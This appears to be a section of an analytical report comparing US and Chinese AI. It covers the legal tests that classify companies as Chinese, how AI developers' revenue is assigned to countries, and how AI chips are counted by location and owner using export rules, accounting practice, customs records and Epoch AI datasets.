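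In the bureau's example, listed Company A owns 35 percent of Company C, and listed Company B owns 15 percent. Their combined stake is 50 percent, so C faces the stricter of its two owners' restrictions. If C owns half of Company D, D is restricted too, although A and B's combined indirect stake in D is only 25 percent. A company half-owned by D would also be restricted, with an indirect stake of 12.5 percent. The rule is based on control at each step rather than on A and B's share of the profits, which halves each time.

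This rule tests whether a company's owners are listed, whether or not they are Chinese. A private company in Shenzhen with no listed owners passes, for example, while a Dubai company owned by a listed Russian company fails.

The bureau asked for comments on whether 50 percent was too high. A listed company that owns 49 percent of a business may well run it if the other shareholders are small and scattered. The bureau thinks exporters would find a second threshold harder to apply because they already use 50 percent for Treasury sanctions. It can also list a company individually, and it tells exporters to treat a large minority stake or shared directors as a warning sign and check further.

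The main difficulty for exporters is the work involved. The list no longer names everyone it restricts, so exporters have to research their customers' owners, and they can be liable even for good-faith mistakes. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* suggests that companies selling ownership data will welcome the rule. The bureau replies that exporters should be doing this research for sanctions anyway. It expected the main change to produce only about 170 more licence applications a year, although exporters would have to check far more customers than that.

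The rule was in force for six weeks. The US government suspended it on 10 November 2025 as part of a trade deal with China, according to *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (Egan, Fisch and colleagues, 2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security later extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). Kharon, a company that sells ownership data, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had signalled the extension in September, citing efforts to reach a broader deal.

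### The Treasury's definition for investors

The Treasury's outbound investment rule, in force since 2 January 2025, restricts American investment in Chinese companies that work on AI, advanced chips or quantum technology. Unlike the Commerce tests, it takes account of the citizenship of individual owners.

A company counts as Chinese if it is incorporated in mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau, or has its headquarters or principal place of business there. It also counts if Chinese citizens or permanent residents, Chinese companies and the Chinese government together hold at least 50 percent of its shares, its votes or the votes on its board. A company is therefore still Chinese if its Chinese founders have sold 70 percent of their shares but kept special stock with most of the votes. Citizens and permanent residents of the United States do not count towards the total, so a founder's green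 card can change a company's classification.

A company outside China with few Chinese shareholders is also covered if it has a stake in a Chinese business that does restricted work, and more than half of its own revenue, net income, capital spending or operating expenses comes from or goes through that business. The provision stops investors from using a foreign holding company to fund a laboratory in China.

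The rule restricts American investment in a Chinese company only if the company does certain kinds of work. In AI, it bans investment in companies that develop, for example, systems for military use or mass surveillance, or any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations. Investors must notify the Treasury of investments in companies that develop some less sensitive systems, including models trained with more than $10^{23}$ operations.

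In December 2025 Congress put the outbound investment programme into law through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act. The act adds technologies and countries, and extends the definition to companies that Chinese entities direct or control even if they own less than half. The Treasury has until March 2027 to issue the regulations, which will determine how much control is enough for a company to be covered. Senator John Cornyn, a sponsor of the act, had attacked Benchmark's investment in Manus as a subsidy to an adversary.

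The definition can also look too broad. If two Chinese citizens meet at a university in Singapore and start a company there, it counts as Chinese even if it never has an office, employee or customer in China. The limits on which work is restricted reduce the effect of this, since most such startups will never train a model large enough for the rule to apply.

### Anthropic's rule for its customers

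Anthropic doesn't offer its models in China, but until September 2025 Chinese groups could still use them through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* then barred companies more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places where Anthropic does not sell, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*. The policy could affect groups such as ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba.

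The policy is part of Anthropic's terms of service, so the company can change it without a vote or a comment period, and rejected customers cannot apply for a licence. An executive put the cost at the "low hundreds of millions of dollars" in revenue, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). A lawyer quoted by TRT World called the policy the first formal, public ban of its kind by a major American AI company.

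Anthropic's policy treats a well-run subsidiary in California the same as its parent in Hangzhou, which some may object to. Anthropic's reason is that Chinese law can compel the parent to share data or help the intelligence services, and that a company under the parent's control would find this hard to resist wherever it operates. This reasoning depends on control, which the 50 percent ownership test only approximates. For example, a Chinese group that owns 45 percent of a company and has the right to appoint its chief executive controls that company, but its stake is too small for the test to count the company as Chinese.

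### Four hard cases

The table assumes that the Chinese group in the last row owns all of its American subsidiary. A "yes" means the company meets the test's definition. The thresholds and exemptions determine whether a restriction applies.

| Company | Headquarters test | Affiliates rule (suspended) | Treasury definition | Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing firm with a Cayman parent | **Yes**: head office in China | **Only if** it is listed or listed owners hold 50% | **Yes**, if it does restricted work | **Yes**: it is in an unsupported region |
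| Singapore firm with a Chinese founder majority | **No**, unless the founders own it through a company with a Chinese head office | **Only if** listed owners hold 50% | **Yes**, if it does restricted work and the founders are not US citizens or residents | **No**, unless the founders own it through a company with a Chinese head office |
| Foreign firm with a 40% Chinese shareholder | **Probably no**: depends on whether the shareholder counts as its parent | **No**, but a warning sign if the shareholder is listed; yes if other listed owners hold 10% | **No**, unless other Chinese owners hold 10% or most of its business runs through China | **No**, unless other companies from unsupported regions hold more than 10% |
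| American subsidiary of a Chinese group | **Yes**: ultimate parent in China | **No**: covers foreign companies only | **Yes**, if it does restricted work | **Yes** |

The Cayman parent does not change the Beijing firm's status, because none of the tests relies on incorporation alone. The American subsidiary counts as Chinese under the headquarters test, but that test governs exports, and renting chips that have stayed in Virginia involves no export.

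Most of the disagreement is over the Singapore firm. The headquarters test and Anthropic's 50 percent threshold both depend on a company at the top of the ownership chain, but this firm's founders are individuals. The same problem arises with the hypothetical company from the earlier illustration of the six rules, because its majority owners are two founders in Beijing. If the 10,000 chips it rents in Malaysia are H100s, it has about 13 times the computing threshold. Yet it is not a covered customer under the wording of the new rule, and the shipment to Malaysia is exempt because the cloud company that owns the chips has its headquarters in the United States.

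The Bureau of Industry and Security partly addresses this in the rule by telling suppliers to check whether anyone in China or another covered country owns or controls a customer, even indirectly. That check would reveal the two founders and give the supplier reason to ask whether Singapore was the real head office or just an address. If the founders made the main decisions from their homes in Beijing, the bureau could argue that the company was headquartered there.

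### Megaspeed and the unknown owner

Each test depends on knowing who owns a company, which can be hard to establish. Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, according to C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks. C4ADS also cites press reports that Megaspeed is the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia. US officials suspect Megaspeed of passing chips on to China. When C4ADS traced the company's ownership, it found a network of ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China.

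A statement that Megaspeed "may have ties" to China is too weak to satisfy any of the tests. The headquarters test requires a parent company with a Chinese head office, and the affiliates rule requires owners who are on a list. An investor applying the Treasury definition would need to know the owners' citizenship and the size of their stakes. Megaspeed's registration and address are both in Singapore, so a compiler who used either would record it as a Singaporean company without noticing a problem.

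Export law makes suppliers responsible for dealing with missing information about a customer's headquarters or ownership. In its guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security treats it as a warning sign when an exporter cannot tell where a customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. The affiliates rule goes further by requiring an exporter that knows a customer has a listed owner, but not how large the stake is, to find out, obtain a licence or rely on an exception.

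Megaspeed's ownership matters less for new shipments under the November rule. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any company in Singapore that lacks an American head office or ultimate parent, so the bureau can examine the owners before the chips leave. In effect, the government now relies on location for every company there that is not American, and Singaporean companies with no connection to China need the same licence.

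A shipment can be held up while a company's status is in doubt, but a statistical table has no equivalent step. If the compiler moved Megaspeed's $4.6 billion of imports from Singapore's column to China's, the US–China gap would change by that amount on the mere possibility that the company is Chinese. The amount belongs in the column for items that the rule cannot place, and the compiler can give the gap with and without it.

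### What a statistician can borrow

The procedures in these tests are the most useful part for anyone compiling US–China comparisons. Each test sets out what to check, and most give a percentage at which ownership starts to count. Adding up related stakes, as the affiliates rule does, keeps a compiler from missing a company that three Chinese investors own in equal parts. Treating shares, votes and board seats separately, as the Treasury does, would improve any database of startups, because founders often keep control after selling most of the shares.

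The Commerce and Treasury tests apply at 50 percent and above, while Anthropic's applies only above 50 percent. If a comparison applied the same test to both countries, a joint venture split equally between a Chinese and an American company would be counted twice under the first threshold and not at all under the second. Governments looking for Chinese companies avoid this problem because they apply their tests to only one side. A US–China comparison needs to assign half of the venture to each country, as it does for models with authors in both.

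The Entity List is a poor substitute for a register of Chinese companies because the government adds organisations for what it believes they have done or might do. Licence records would also misrepresent Chinese computing power, because they leave out clusters of fewer than 760 H100s, recommender systems and chips in the United States. The monthly reports on American companies in the five Asian and South American countries are more promising, because they could show how many chips those companies are receiving in each country if the bureau published the totals.

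Wrongly treating a company as Chinese can also matter less in export enforcement than in a count of companies. Suppose 100 Singaporean companies have unknown owners and 20 of them are really Chinese. An exporter that treats all 100 as suspect delays 80 legitimate orders but lets no restricted chips through, and a government may accept those delays. Applying the same caution to a count of Chinese companies gives 100 instead of 20.

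Finally, legal definitions change for reasons unrelated to the companies. Even if no company's ownership had changed, a count of restricted firms based on the affiliates rule would have jumped on 29 September 2025 and dropped back six weeks later because of a trade deal, and it might jump again in January 2027. A compiler who uses a legal test should therefore apply the version from a single date to every year in the series.

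## Revenue earned outside a company's home country

Large AI developers sell abroad, so classifying a company as American or Chinese does not determine which country its revenue belongs to. A foreign sale can also pass through several subsidiaries before it appears in the accounts that investors read.

### One sale in four countries

Suppose an American AI company sells a $100 subscription to an engineering firm in Germany. The company's Irish subsidiary signs the contract and sends the invoice. It pays $40 to the American parent, which runs the model on its own servers in the United States, and $50 to a Bermuda subsidiary that owns the rights to the model. The remaining $10 pays the Irish sales staff.

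| Measure | Germany | Ireland | Bermuda | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending by customers | **$100** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sales booked with outside customers | 0 | **$100** | 0 | 0 |
| Contribution to GDP | 0 | $10 | **$50** | $40 |
| Revenue in the parent's accounts | 0 | 0 | 0 | **$100** |

The GDP row does not account for what these companies buy from suppliers. Trade statistics differ again, showing Germany importing $100 of services from Ireland and the United States exporting only $40, although Americans built the model and run it.

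The parent's figure is $100 because accountants *consolidate* the group: they add up the subsidiaries' accounts and remove sales between them. An analyst who simply added up the separate accounts would get $190, because this would count the $40 and the $50 twice.

If the parent had kept the rights to the model, Bermuda's $50 would be American output. The sale would then add $90 to American GDP instead of $40, even though the engineers, servers and customer would be the same. The sale adds $90 to American gross national income in either case, because that measure includes the Bermuda subsidiary's profit.

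The first and last rows of the table are the ones that people most often confuse. Spending by customers in a country is the size of its AI *market*, while the parents' accounts give the income of its AI *companies*. For any country,

$$R = M - F + X$$

where *R* is the revenue of the country's own companies, *M* is what its customers spend, *F* is the part of that spending that goes to foreign companies, and *X* is what its companies sell abroad. The German sale raises both *M* and *F* by $100 for Germany, so the German market grows and German AI companies earn nothing. For the United States it raises *X* and *R*.

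China is unusual because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models there. Foreign companies' sales of AI models in China (*F*) are therefore small, and Chinese developers' revenue is roughly the size of the Chinese market plus their sales abroad.

### How profit shifting moves recorded output

Bermuda's $50 is an example of *profit shifting*, the booking of profits in low-tax countries. Official statistics record the output where the rights are held, as in the United Nations' example of a software company that transfers its programs abroad. *Offshore Profit Shifting and Domestic Productivity Measurement* (Guvenen and Ruhl, 2018) points out that this follows from the international guidelines and is not a mistake by the statisticians.

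Corporate profit shifting can greatly distort a small country's economic statistics. Equitable Growth's *How corporate profit-shifting distorts the measurement of U.S. productivity* gives the example of Ireland, whose economy officially grew by 26.3 percent in 2015.

Researchers can correct for this by dividing a multinational's worldwide profit among countries in proportion to its real activity in each. If the United States accounts for 70 percent of a company's wages and 50 percent of its sales to unaffiliated customers, and the two measures count equally, the method assigns 60 percent of the company's profit to the United States, regardless of where the company reported it for tax purposes.

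*Offshore Profit Shifting and Aggregate Measurement* (Guvenen, Mataloni and colleagues, 2022), the source of the best-known estimate for American multinationals, estimates that an average of 38 percent of the income that official statistics attributed to American direct investment abroad between 1982 and 2016 should have been attributed to the United States. The profits shifted out of the country grew rapidly from the mid-1990s to 2010 and then declined.

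For every $100 of that foreign income, the correction moves $38 to the United States. American GDP rises by $38, and the same amount is counted as an export of services, which shrinks the trade deficit. Income from abroad falls by $38, so foreign investments look less profitable. Gross national income does not change, because the fall in income from abroad offsets the rise in GDP. Labor's share of income falls because output is larger while wages stay the same. Guvenen and colleagues report all of these results except the one for gross national income, which follows from the arithmetic. They also find faster productivity growth in the late 1990s and early 2000s, when a growing part of American output was being left out of the domestic figures.

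*Did the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act Reduce Profit Shifting* (2026) cites a similar number, from estimates that multinationals worldwide shift close to 40 percent of their foreign profits to tax havens. That number is a share of the profits that companies from all countries book outside their headquarters country, not a measure of the output any one country has lost.

Neither figure covers the AI boom, and applying 38 percent to AI revenue would be wrong. A company needs profits before it can shift them, and the leading American developers have had few. *OpenAI财务数据* (杨, 2026) reports that OpenAI had an operating loss of $20.9 billion in 2025. Sacra's *Anthropic*, citing the company's share-listing documents, reports an operating loss of $1.26 billion in the first nine months of 2026. For now, profit shifting matters more for the large, profitable companies that sell these developers computing power.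 Profit shifting also leaves consolidated revenue unchanged, so it distorts comparisons based on GDP or trade figures far more than those based on companies' own accounts.

### What the Chinese developers earn

Comparisons of AI revenue usually assign everything a company earns to the country where it has its headquarters. Cheryl Wu and Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI did this in *How do Chinese AI companies make money?* (October 2026). According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, they found that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10 percent as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

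*国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, a Chinese press summary by 张, gives the company figures as annualized revenue, which is a recent month's revenue scaled up to a full year. Anthropic has $65 billion and OpenAI $40 billion, for a total of $105 billion. The Chinese companies total $11 billion: ByteDance has $4 billion, Alibaba $2.4 billion, Zhipu $1.8 billion, Moonshot and DeepSeek about $1 billion each, and MiniMax $0.8 billion. The ratio of the two totals is about 9.5 to 1.

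Rhodium Group, an American research firm, reached much the same result a few weeks earlier. It put seven Chinese developers, the same six plus the video company Kuaishou, at $10.7 billion, according to 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). The two firms probably drew on many of the same disclosures, so their agreement is weaker support than two independent estimates would be. The Rhodium figures in China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) match Epoch's for both American companies and for ByteDance, Alibaba, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax, but differ for DeepSeek, which Rhodium puts at only $500 million.

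Neither comparison covers all of either country's AI industry. The American totals leave out Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, while the Chinese totals include two similar companies, ByteDance and Alibaba. 张 notes that the figures for these two mainly represent sales of access to models, which are only part of their AI business. Alibaba reported $1.82 billion from AI-related products in the second quarter of 2026, an annual rate of $7.3 billion and three times the amount in the comparison. Using this wider definition for Alibaba would be fair only if the American cloud companies' equivalent sales were also counted, which would raise the American total too.

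Of the six companies that make up the $11 billion, MiniMax, one of the smallest, has the clearest figures for revenue from outside China. It earned $79.0 million in 2025, more than 70 percent of it from international markets, according to MiniMax (2026). Yicai's *MiniMax’s Stock Jumps After Chinese AI Startup's Annual Revenue More Than Doubles* puts the share at about 73 percent, or roughly $58 million from abroad and $21 million from China. The headquarters rule still counts MiniMax as a Chinese company because it is based in Shanghai, even though most of its revenue comes from foreign customers.

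Many smaller Chinese developers also look abroad for customers. The Star's *Chinese AI app startups lag behind US peers in making money* (2025) cites a report by Unique Research and Tech Buzz China that called overseas expansion their default strategy because they earn much less than their American counterparts. In August 2025, only four of the 100 private-company AI apps with the highest recurring revenue were Chinese.

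Zhipu, which also trades as Z.ai, earned 73.7 percent of its 2025 revenue from installing private systems for customers, 张 reports. It served Chinese government agencies, state-owned companies and banks. In one project with a city-owned investment group in Hangzhou, it built models for public transport, flood control and road maintenance. This kind of work suggests that only a small share of its revenue came from abroad.

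Zhipu was a much smaller company in 2025, however. Its annualized revenue rose from $74 million in January 2026 to $1.6 billion in August, according to Rhodium figures published in 凤凰网. Private installations fell to 13.5 percent of revenue in the first half of 2026 as Zhipu moved to selling online access to its models, which customers in any country can buy. A foreign share calculated from the 2025 accounts would therefore describe business that makes up very little of Zhipu's current revenue.

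ByteDance has large foreign sales, but they come mostly from advertising and shopping on TikTok. The $4 billion attributed to it in the comparison is mainly what businesses spend on models through Volcano Engine, its cloud arm. Applying the foreign share of ByteDance's total sales to that amount would treat TikTok's foreign sales as if they were AI exports.

### Foreign customers of the American developers

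About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). Its total revenue that year was $4.585 billion, according to Rijo's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (2026), so about $1.5 billion was foreign. The parent company is incorporated in Delaware and has its head office in San Francisco, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so both its registration and its head office place it in the United States.

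The customer's country is itself an approximation. Companies often take it from a billing address, and a German carmaker that buys subscriptions for its staff in five countries may receive one bill in Munich. (Nvidia's sales by country have a similar weakness, because the buyer's address need not be where the chips end up.)

OpenAI's revenue is harder to assign by country because the leaked 2025 accounts that 杨 describes show $13.07 billion of revenue without a geographic split. They include $867 million that OpenAI received from SoftBank, a Japanese investment group. If all of that was revenue and SoftBank counts as the customer, one Japanese buyer accounted for 6.6 percent of OpenAI's sales. The total foreign share must be considerably higher, since ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users worldwide.

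A company-wide foreign share of revenue would be as misleading for Amazon, Google and Microsoft as it is for ByteDance. Amazon's sales include online shopping, Google's include advertising, and Microsoft's include Windows and Office. The calculation below leaves out the American cloud businesses because it would need the foreign share of each one's revenue from AI services.

### The ratio by seller and by customer

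A comparison of Anthropic and MiniMax in 2025 needs the fewest assumptions, because both companies' foreign shares of revenue are known. When revenue is assigned to the country of the seller's headquarters, Anthropic's $4.585 billion is 58 times MiniMax's $79 million. When it is assigned to the customer's country, Anthropic's American sales of about $3.06 billion are 143 times MiniMax's Chinese sales of about $21 million. The ratio more than doubles because MiniMax earned a much larger share of its revenue abroad than Anthropic did.

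The same calculation for all eight companies in Epoch's comparison needs guesses. Let *a* be the share of the American companies' revenue that comes from American customers, *h* the share of the Chinese companies' revenue that comes from Chinese customers, and *e* the share of the Chinese companies' revenue that comes from Americans. With revenue in billions of dollars,

$$\text{ratio by customer}=\frac{105\,a+11\,e}{11\,h}$$

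The formula divides what American customers pay the eight companies by what Chinese customers pay them. It assumes that OpenAI and Anthropic sell nothing in China.

If OpenAI earns two-thirds of its revenue in the United States, as Anthropic did in 2025, American customers pay the two companies $70 billion and customers elsewhere pay them $35 billion. The table uses three different assumptions about the Chinese firms. Each range runs from none of their foreign customers being American to all of them being American.

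| Rule and assumption | American column ($bn) | Chinese column ($bn) | Ratio | Gap ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **By seller's headquarters** | 105 | 11 | 9.5 | 94 |
| **By customer**, if only MiniMax sells abroad (73%) | 70–71 | 10.4 | 6.7–6.8 | 60 |
| **By customer**, if the four startups sell 73% abroad and ByteDance and Alibaba sell nothing abroad | 70–73 | 7.6 | 9.2–9.6 | 62–66 |
| **By customer**, if all six sell 73% abroad | 70–78 | 3.0 | 24–26 | 67–75 |

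In every case the gap in dollars shrinks by at least a fifth, because $35 billion moves from the American total to other countries. The ratio can rise or fall. If the Chinese firms have no American customers, it equals 9.5 × *a*/*h*, so it stays the same when the two groups earn equal shares of their revenue at home. It falls if the Chinese firms earn a larger share at home than the American firms do, and rises if they earn a smaller share.

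The ratio is most likely about 7 to 9, between the first two customer scenarios. ByteDance and Alibaba make up more than half of the Chinese total, and much of their model business serves companies in China. MiniMax, the only one of the six with a reported foreign share in the table, makes up 7 percent of the Chinese total.

If half of OpenAI's revenue came from abroad instead of a third, American customers would be paying the two developers $63 billion, and the lower end of the middle scenario would drop from 9.2 to 8.3.

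A more serious weakness is that both foreign shares date from 2025, and the companies have grown a lot since. Anthropic's annualized revenue is now about 14 times what it earned in 2025, and MiniMax's is about 10 times. Their newer customers may live in quite different places.

The result is also not the ratio of the American AI market to the Chinese one, because it omits what Americans spend on models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, what Chinese customers spend with Tencent, Baidu and hundreds of smaller firms, and what customers in both countries buy from companies in third countries. Relocated startups such as Manus make a count by seller more uncertain, but a count by customer can include their sales whether or not the company is considered Chinese.

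### When a cloud resells a developer's model

Adding the American clouds to the comparison could also mean counting some revenue twice. Many customers buy Claude, Anthropic's model, through Amazon or Google, and both the developer and the cloud may record revenue from the same purchase.

In 2025, about $2.16 billion of Anthropic's sales, 47 percent of the total, went through these two clouds, up from 11 percent in 2023. In *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, 龙 relays these figures from Reuters' reporting on the prospectus. Reuters calculated that Anthropic paid the clouds about $351 million, or 16 cents per dollar of these sales.

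Accounting rules require the companies to decide which of them is the *principal*, the one that provides the service to the customer, and which is the *agent* that arranges the sale. The principal books the full price, and the agent books only its fee. Anthropic treats itself as the principal because it sets the price and delivers the service. If a customer pays $100, the possibilities are:

| Who is the principal | Developer's revenue | Cloud's revenue | Sum | Payment between them |
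|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $100 | $16 | **$116** | $16 |
| Cloud | $84 | $100 | **$184** | $84 |

The customer spent $100 in both cases. A compiler has to subtract the payment between the two companies to get back to that figure.

OpenAI has told investors and staff that Anthropic's method inflates its revenue by billions of dollars, and Anthropic replies that it follows established accounting rules. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* notes that American accounting standards permit both approaches. OpenAI's complaint has some merit when an investor compares the two developers, but Anthropic's method counts less revenue twice in a national total. Adding Anthropic's 2025 revenue to the cloud companies' revenue counts $351 million twice with Anthropic as principal, and would have counted about $1.8 billion twice with the cloud companies as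 principals.

The dispute hardly affects Epoch's ratio, which excludes Amazon and Google. If Anthropic still pays cloud providers the same share of its revenue as in 2025, about 7.7 percent, the fees on $65 billion come to $5 billion. Subtracting them lowers the American total to $100 billion and the ratio from 9.5 to 9.1.

Whether Anthropic or a cloud provider counts as the principal in a sale could also affect which country the revenue is assigned to. Suppose a Japanese bank buys Claude through Amazon. If Anthropic is the principal, the bank is its customer and the revenue is Japanese. If Amazon is the principal, Anthropic's customer is arguably Amazon, and the revenue is American. Nearly half of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came through cloud providers, so a change of accounting method could noticeably reduce its reported foreign share even if the same people kept using the model.

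OpenAI and Microsoft have a similar overlap. OpenAI must pay Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue through 2030, according to The Decoder, and it also buys computing power from Microsoft. In 2025 it paid Microsoft $17.2 billion, more than the $13.1 billion it received from customers, and investors covered the difference. Adding the two figures gives $30.3 billion of "American AI revenue." Subtracting the payments from OpenAI's sales, as a simple value-added calculation would, gives minus $4.1 billion. The $13.1 billion that final customers paid is the sensible measure of the market's size.

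These overlaps inflate only the American total, because the developer and the cloud are both American. A sale can count toward both countries' totals when an American cloud offers a Chinese model. In October 2026 Amazon added Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Bedrock, its service for renting models, under a revenue-sharing agreement whose terms are not public. Moonshot is seeking up to 30 percent of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn from its Kimi K3 model, according to the Reuters reporting that 张 cites.

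At that maximum rate, an American customer who pays an American cloud provider $100 to use Kimi K3 generates $100 of revenue for the provider and $30 for Moonshot. Once the compiler removes the $30 overlap, the headquarters rule assigns $70 to the United States and $30 to China. The use rule assigns all $100 to the United States, and the origin rule assigns it all to China.

A Chinese developer often receives nothing when other companies sell access to its models. DeepSeek publishes its models' *weights*, the trained numbers that anyone with enough chips can use to run them, and other companies sell access to the models without paying DeepSeek. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek receives only about 8 percent of what customers spend on its models. The rest goes to other hosts, and the headquarters rule assigns it to those companies' home countries.

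Moonshot tries to recover some of this income through its licence, which requires a separate commercial agreement from any company that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in annual revenue. The licence may be hard to enforce because American copyright law generally requires a human author, so a court might not protect weights produced by automated training. Moonshot would also need to find out which companies use its model and what they earn from it. If the licence failed, $30 of every $100 in such sales would count as American revenue instead of Chinese, widening the US–China gap by $60.

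## Counting AI chips by location and by owner

Each AI chip sits in one building, so compute should be easier to assign to a country than revenue, which a company can book almost anywhere. But nobody keeps a register of the world's AI chips, so analysts work out national totals from Nvidia's reported sales, customs records, lists of known data centers, or estimates of who owns the chips. China's share of the world total ranges from just over 5 percent to 15 percent, depending on the method.

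### Nvidia's sales by country

Nvidia sells most of the world's AI chips and has to report its revenue by geographic area. For years it assigned revenue to places by the customer's billing address. In its annual report for the year to January 2025, it attributed $23.7 billion to Singapore, which was 18 percent of total revenue and more than it attributed to mainland China and Hong Kong together. Shipments to Singapore came to less than 2 percent of revenue, because large customers had centralised their invoicing there and took delivery elsewhere.

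Because of the gap, some observers suspected that the missing chips were going to China. Nvidia's finance chief told investors in August 2025 that more than 99 percent of the data center compute revenue billed to Singapore was for American customers. If the same share applied to the $23.7 billion, counting those sales under the buyers' home country would have raised the American share of Nvidia's revenue from 47 percent to about 65 percent.

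Nvidia appears to have switched in late 2025 to assigning sales to the country where the customer has its headquarters. This removes most of the Singapore effect, but the country assigned still depends on who counts as the customer. As Epoch AI notes, Nvidia often sells through server manufacturers. Many of these are Taiwanese, so a chip that one of them builds into a server for Microsoft could be counted as a Taiwanese sale, an American one or, under the old basis, a Singaporean one, regardless of where the chip runs.

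Revenue is also a poor measure of compute, particularly for China. Chinese customers spent almost $18 billion on the H20, a chip that Nvidia slowed down to comply with US export rules, and received about 220,000 H100-equivalents, at roughly $80,000 each. In the largest smuggling case US prosecutors have brought, the servers cost about $18,000 per H100-equivalent at the manufacturer's price. While the H20 was on sale, China's share of Nvidia's revenue would have overstated its share of Nvidia's compute several times over.

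### Customs records

Customs records come closer to a count by location because they track goods rather than invoices. The compute that stays in a country is roughly its imports, minus its re-exports, plus what it produces for its own use. Domestic production matters for China because customs records don't include Huawei chips that are made and installed there.

On 27 October 2026, Epoch AI launched an explorer built on customs and domestic production data. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent, including Chinese-made chips, in China. The remaining 18 percent or so is in other countries, and includes American-owned data centers in Malaysia and the chips that Chinese companies rent there.

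Customs officers record goods by type, and most chips cross borders inside other products. According to AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), the United States reported $40 billion of chip imports in 2023, about 3 percent of the world total. Those imports, together with the roughly 10 percent of the world's chips that the country makes itself, account for only half of the chips it consumes. The rest presumably arrived in phones, cars and computers. A count of AI chips therefore has to include imports of servers, but the customs category for servers also covers machines without AI chips.

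*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, calculates average values of $350,000 to $450,000 per server for shipments involving Indonesia and Malaysia. Ordinary servers cost far less, so the article concludes that many of these servers contained AI chips.

Two countries can also record the same server differently. If a server made in Taiwan goes to Malaysia and then to China, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia, while China records an import from Taiwan because its officials ask where the goods were made. China therefore reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. A count based on exporters' records would put the server in Malaysia, while one based on importers' records could put it in both Malaysia and China unless Malaysia had recorded it leaving.

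Malaysia's records seem to miss some server exports. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it. Part of it could be servers that Malaysia recorded as exports to a third country, and part could be ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China.

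### Lists of known data centers

Researchers can also count chips by finding the buildings that house them, instead of tracking shipments. Epoch AI's cluster database uses public evidence to list large groups of AI chips, with the location, owner and estimated performance of each. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which introduced the database, attributed about 75 percent of the dataset's total performance to the United States and 15 percent to China. Epoch AI gave the same shares for May 2025.

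These shares include only the clusters that the researchers found. Epoch estimates that its database covered 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI cluster performance in early 2025. A newer list of the largest "frontier" data centers also covers a minority of the world's compute. The national shares therefore depend heavily on how easy clusters are to find in each country.

If the true split is 72 to 10, as in the customs data, and the list contains 15 percent of American compute, it would have to contain about 22 percent of Chinese compute to show the United States only five times ahead. A modest difference in coverage of the two countries is therefore enough to raise China's share from 10 percent to 15. Some of the difference between those shares may also be real, because China's share of the world's compute has been falling and the list's figures are older.

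Federal Reserve staff (2026) used the database to compare national AI investment, and treated its Chinese entries as lower-bound estimates because coverage is limited and China discloses little. That is right for the quantity of Chinese compute, but China's *share* could still be below 15 percent because the American entries are also incomplete.

Lists are much better for individual sites than for national totals. Unlike customs records, they let Epoch estimate, for example, that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest.

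### Ownership estimates

Epoch AI's chip-owners data ignores location and asks which companies control the chips. The estimate proceeds in five steps:

1. Estimate how many of each chip the designers have sold, from their revenue, average prices and any disclosed volumes.
2. Divide Nvidia's chips among the largest buyers. Nvidia says that its top four or five customers bring in about half of its data center revenue, and financial analysts estimate how the half splits. Through 2024 Microsoft had about 21 percent of that revenue, Meta 11 percent, and Amazon and Google 8 percent each.
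3. Check the result against what the buyers say they invest. Meta's spending grew so fast in 2025 that Epoch raised its share to about 13 percent.
4. Assign Google's and Amazon's own chip designs to Google and Amazon, and all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese customers.
5. Assign the chips that Nvidia and AMD designed for the Chinese market to Chinese customers, and put whatever remains in a category called "Other".

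The second step needs a correction for price. If hyperscalers make up a fraction *h* of the market and get a discount *d*, each of their dollars buys more chips than the average dollar does, by a factor of

$$\frac{1-hd}{1-d}$$

With half the market and a discount of 5 to 10 percent, the correction factor is 1.03 to 1.06. This correction is small compared with the uncertainty about the shares, especially for Oracle, which few analysts covered before 2025.

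By this method, the five hyperscalers owned 71 percent of the world's cumulative AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google held about a quarter of the total, mostly in chips it designed itself. Chinese companies combined owned just over 5 percent, less than any one of the leading American hyperscalers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

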